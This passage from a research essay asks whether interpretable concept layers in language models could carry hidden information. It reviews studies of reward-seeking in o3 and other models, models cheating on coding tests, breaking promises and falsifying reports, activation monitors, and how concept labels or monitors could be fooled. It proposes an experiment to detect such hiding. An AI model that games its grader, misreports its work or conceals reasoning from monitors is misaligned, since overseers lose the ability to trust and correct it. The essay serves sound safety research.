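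| Select-then-predict, joint training | The choice of what to show | Yes | Score the selection with a separately trained predictor |
| Sparse language model | Exact values, and units with several functions | Yes, within the limits of sparsity | Delete random parts outside the circuit |

Only hard concepts with independent training come close to removing both the capacity and the reward, and they often reduce accuracy. The other designs rely on testing. Researchers have mostly used the tests in the table to measure averages over ordinary inputs, where rare behaviour hardly shows.

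The reward column also covers only the training loss. A model that acts to bring about later results, such as staying in use without further changes, can have a reason to give a misleading concept score even when no term in the loss rewards it. Training the encoder and the label predictor separately wouldn't remove that incentive from the encoder.

In a language model, information can also travel outside the readable layer. Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B's named concepts, unnamed concepts and remainder as separate channels that people can inspect. But attention moves information between positions in the text inside the main network, before the concept layer, so intermediate results could pass from one sentence to the next without appearing as concepts.

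### Reporting what the labeller would believe

Concept labels are supposed to make a unit represent the concept it is named after. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how training on human labels could fail to do this. Their imaginary system, SmartVault, guards a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and the system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. This goes wrong if an action makes the camera show the diamond in place after a thief has taken it.

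To predict that video correctly, the network must somehow represent the tampering. So the designers add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the network's internal values to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes that people understand well enough to label.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The "direct translator" converts the network's internal values into human terms. For example, if the network represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location in that representation and reports whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

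The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever the labellers are right, so if all the training labels are correct, both have the same loss and training could produce either. They differ when the video fools people into thinking the diamond is safe, because the simulator then reports that it is. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training scenes, the direct translator disagrees with those 10 labels, while the simulator can match all 1,000.

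Christiano and colleagues present this as a way the training could fail, not as a forecast. They find it plausible at first sight that the direct translator is the more natural solution, since the network has already inferred what is happening. But it is hard to write a loss term that guarantees training will produce a direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the network's internal state, which a human simulator mostly ignores. A simulator could earn this reward without becoming more truthful, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

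A concept layer reports on a fixed list of concepts. Training makes the "bone spur" unit match what radiologists write, which is the same as detecting bone spurs only where radiologists are right. For features that anyone can see, such as wing colour, careful labels leave little room for a gap between matching the label and detecting the feature. Careless labels leave more room. Koh and colleagues give every bird of a species the same labels, so an encoder can fit them by reporting what is typical of the species rather than what the image shows.

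The argument is strongest for concepts that labellers can't check. Suppose designers add a concept called "honest answer" to a language model and label it from the text alone, as Guide Labs does for Steerling-8B's concepts. A false statement that fools the labeller gets the same label as a true one. Training then teaches the concept's unit to detect text that seems honest to the labeller, so the unit scores well on any test that uses the same labeller. This can happen even if the model has no aim to deceive. But if a model did act to gain approval, an internal estimate of what the reader will believe would be very useful for hiding.

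### Whether training favours the grader

Some evidence suggests that training can make a model act to gain approval. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A belief here is information that the model learned in training and acts on.

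A model that follows its users and one that follows its grader behave alike as long as users and grader favour the same thing. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model and trained each copy on roughly 9,200 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of Python code and users prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so neither copy can simply imitate an example. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the gap is

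R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(users prefer f, grader prefers the alternative).

A positive gap means the grader's preference has more influence. The researchers checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

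They then tested OpenAI's o3 at four stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

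Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either break the promise or fail the task. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

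| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The late model had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word. At the early stage, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

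The method also gave larger gaps for two models that learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These results have important limits. The o3 evidence comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents creates a new model and may change more than the intended belief. Documents about one party may also be more convincing than those about another, though this can't explain why the gap widened during the run.

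In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that poorly designed documents could cause a negative result on a new model, so either Olmo 3 lacks the tendency or the test missed it.

A model can also try to please a grader without hiding this from a reader. The late o3 model often described the conflict openly in its written reasoning. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late models mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to please it in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained such an action without mentioning the grader, though this doesn't establish concealment.

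Reading a model's internal activations is worthwhile because they can reveal what its written reasoning omits. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading. But the monitor would be less trustworthy if training had rewarded the model for activations that look harmless, as it would if graders read a concept layer during training. Penalising a model's readable reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing without changing the model's conduct.

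### How a tendency can spread without a reward of its own

Training can strengthen a trait that no grader looks for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form,

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose half of a model's outputs sound confident, and the grader accepts 60% of those and 40% of the others. The covariance between confident tone and reward is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the average reward is 0.5. If training reproduces outputs in proportion to their reward, the share of confident outputs rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%, even if the grader ignores tone.

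In the paper's artificial example, the reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with the reward and less common if they correlated negatively. The paper applies the same equation to small language models, including traits in their internal activations. A unit in a readable layer could likewise become more active because it tends to accompany success, regardless of its label.

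Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. It could help explain why reward-seeking becomes more common during training, but a model can seek reward without making its readable parts misleading.

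Readable text can also lose its meaning without any strategy on the model's part. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that when a model is trained by reinforcement learning on answers a program can check, the language of its written reasoning can drift without limit. In experiments, the language drifted on tasks that were new to the underlying model. Koller also proved that limiting the drift limits the expected reward, much as a strict concept loss can lower accuracy.

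Researchers at OpenAI had a related problem late in a training run, when some of a model's reasoning about grading became so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether the model classified a situation as training or as a test. If reasoning can become this hard to follow on its own, its obscurity doesn't show that the model is hiding something.

### Reasons to expect less hiding

Architectural limits hold whatever the model's aims. If a cell in PixPNet can't receive pixels from the far side of a photograph, no incentive will change that. Similarly, 22 hard concepts can carry at most 22 bits per input. This argument favours narrow designs. It is less reassuring about Steerling-8B, because the choice of 32 active concepts from 33,732 could in principle carry about 360 bits at each position, even without counting the unnamed concepts.

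A wide channel is safer if training doesn't reward a model for hiding information in it. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), one model describes a photograph in words, and a separately trained classifier labels the photograph from that description alone. The description could hide a lot of information, but the classifier's errors can't change how the first model writes, so training the classifier doesn't teach the first model to hide any. This protection would end if developers later rewarded the first model when the classifier was right.

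Limiting the information in concept scores doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) tests a penalty on information that the scores carry about the input, while preserving information about the answer. The penalty improved results across six kinds of concept model and three benchmarks. However, it may spare hidden information that helps with the answer, which a reward-seeking model would have most reason to keep. Almudévar and colleagues' penalty is stricter because it targets anything in a score beyond its own concept.

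Another argument is that Steerling-8B learns its named concepts while it learns language, before anyone rewards it for pleasing a grader. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses "rich-get-richer dynamics" to illustrate why a model's state before reinforcement learning may matter. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model already produces, and frequent behaviour has more chances to earn reward. If the model already uses its concepts as labelled and almost never conceals anything, later training may entrench that behaviour.

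*Physics of RL* gives a reason to doubt that a good start is enough. In its toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it is very rare at first, if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Finding out whether developers can make reward-seeking rare enough to keep it from dominating would take real training runs.

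Developers can also change what they reward. OpenAI built a collection of realistic conversations to train models in traits such as honesty, openness to correction and the ability to explain their own thinking, and it reports encouraging evidence for this approach. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that models that pursue reward or similar goals are far from certain to arise, partly because some training techniques let well-intentioned models score nearly as well. But where a grader can't check an explanation, a merely convincing one gets as much reward as a true one.

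Guide Labs' measures suggest that larger models may also match named concepts better on average. This should reduce ordinary confusion, such as mixing up two similar topics. But a better match is weaker evidence against hiding, because a more capable network should also be better at predicting what a labeller will believe, and that would raise agreement with the labels too.

### The experiment that is missing

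Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a model with an interpretable architecture an incentive to hide. Højmark and colleagues studied ordinary language models. Pruthi and colleagues used interpretable architectures, as did Baniecki and Biecek, but both teams wrote the deception into the training objective.

Researchers could test this by giving a language model with named concepts a task where some fact, such as an applicant's gender, helps it earn reward. A reviewer would read the concept layer and penalise the model whenever the "gender" concept affected the answer. The model could then stop using gender, keep using it openly and accept the penalty, or keep using it in a way the concept layer doesn't show. To tell these apart, researchers would change only the applicant's gender and record both the answer and how much the "gender" concept contributed to it. If the answer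 changes but the contribution doesn't, the model is using gender in a way the reviewer can't see.

Ordinary gaming could produce the same result, because the penalty pushes the information elsewhere whether or not the model represents the reviewer. To isolate strategy, researchers could borrow the method of contrasting beliefs. They would train two copies on documents that differ only in whether reviewers read the concept layer or just the answers, and then give both copies the same inputs with no further penalty. Let H be the share of cases in which gender changes the answer but not the concept's contribution. The quantity to measure is

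H(reviewers read the concepts) − H(reviewers read only the answers).

A clearly positive difference would mean the readable layer depends on the model's beliefs about its readers. Repeating the test with fewer unnamed units, or with hard concepts, would show how much narrow channels help. Labels that people had checked independently would guard against errors shared with the original labeller. An opponent that searches for misleading cases, like Morgana in the Merlin-Arthur design, could find ones that random sampling misses.

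A difference near zero would be harder to interpret, because the documents might not have changed the model's beliefs, or the measurements might miss the channel it uses. Researchers would therefore also need to test a model they had trained to hide when it believes reviewers read its concepts. If the test failed to catch that model, a negative result for another model would be weak evidence that it wasn't hiding anything.
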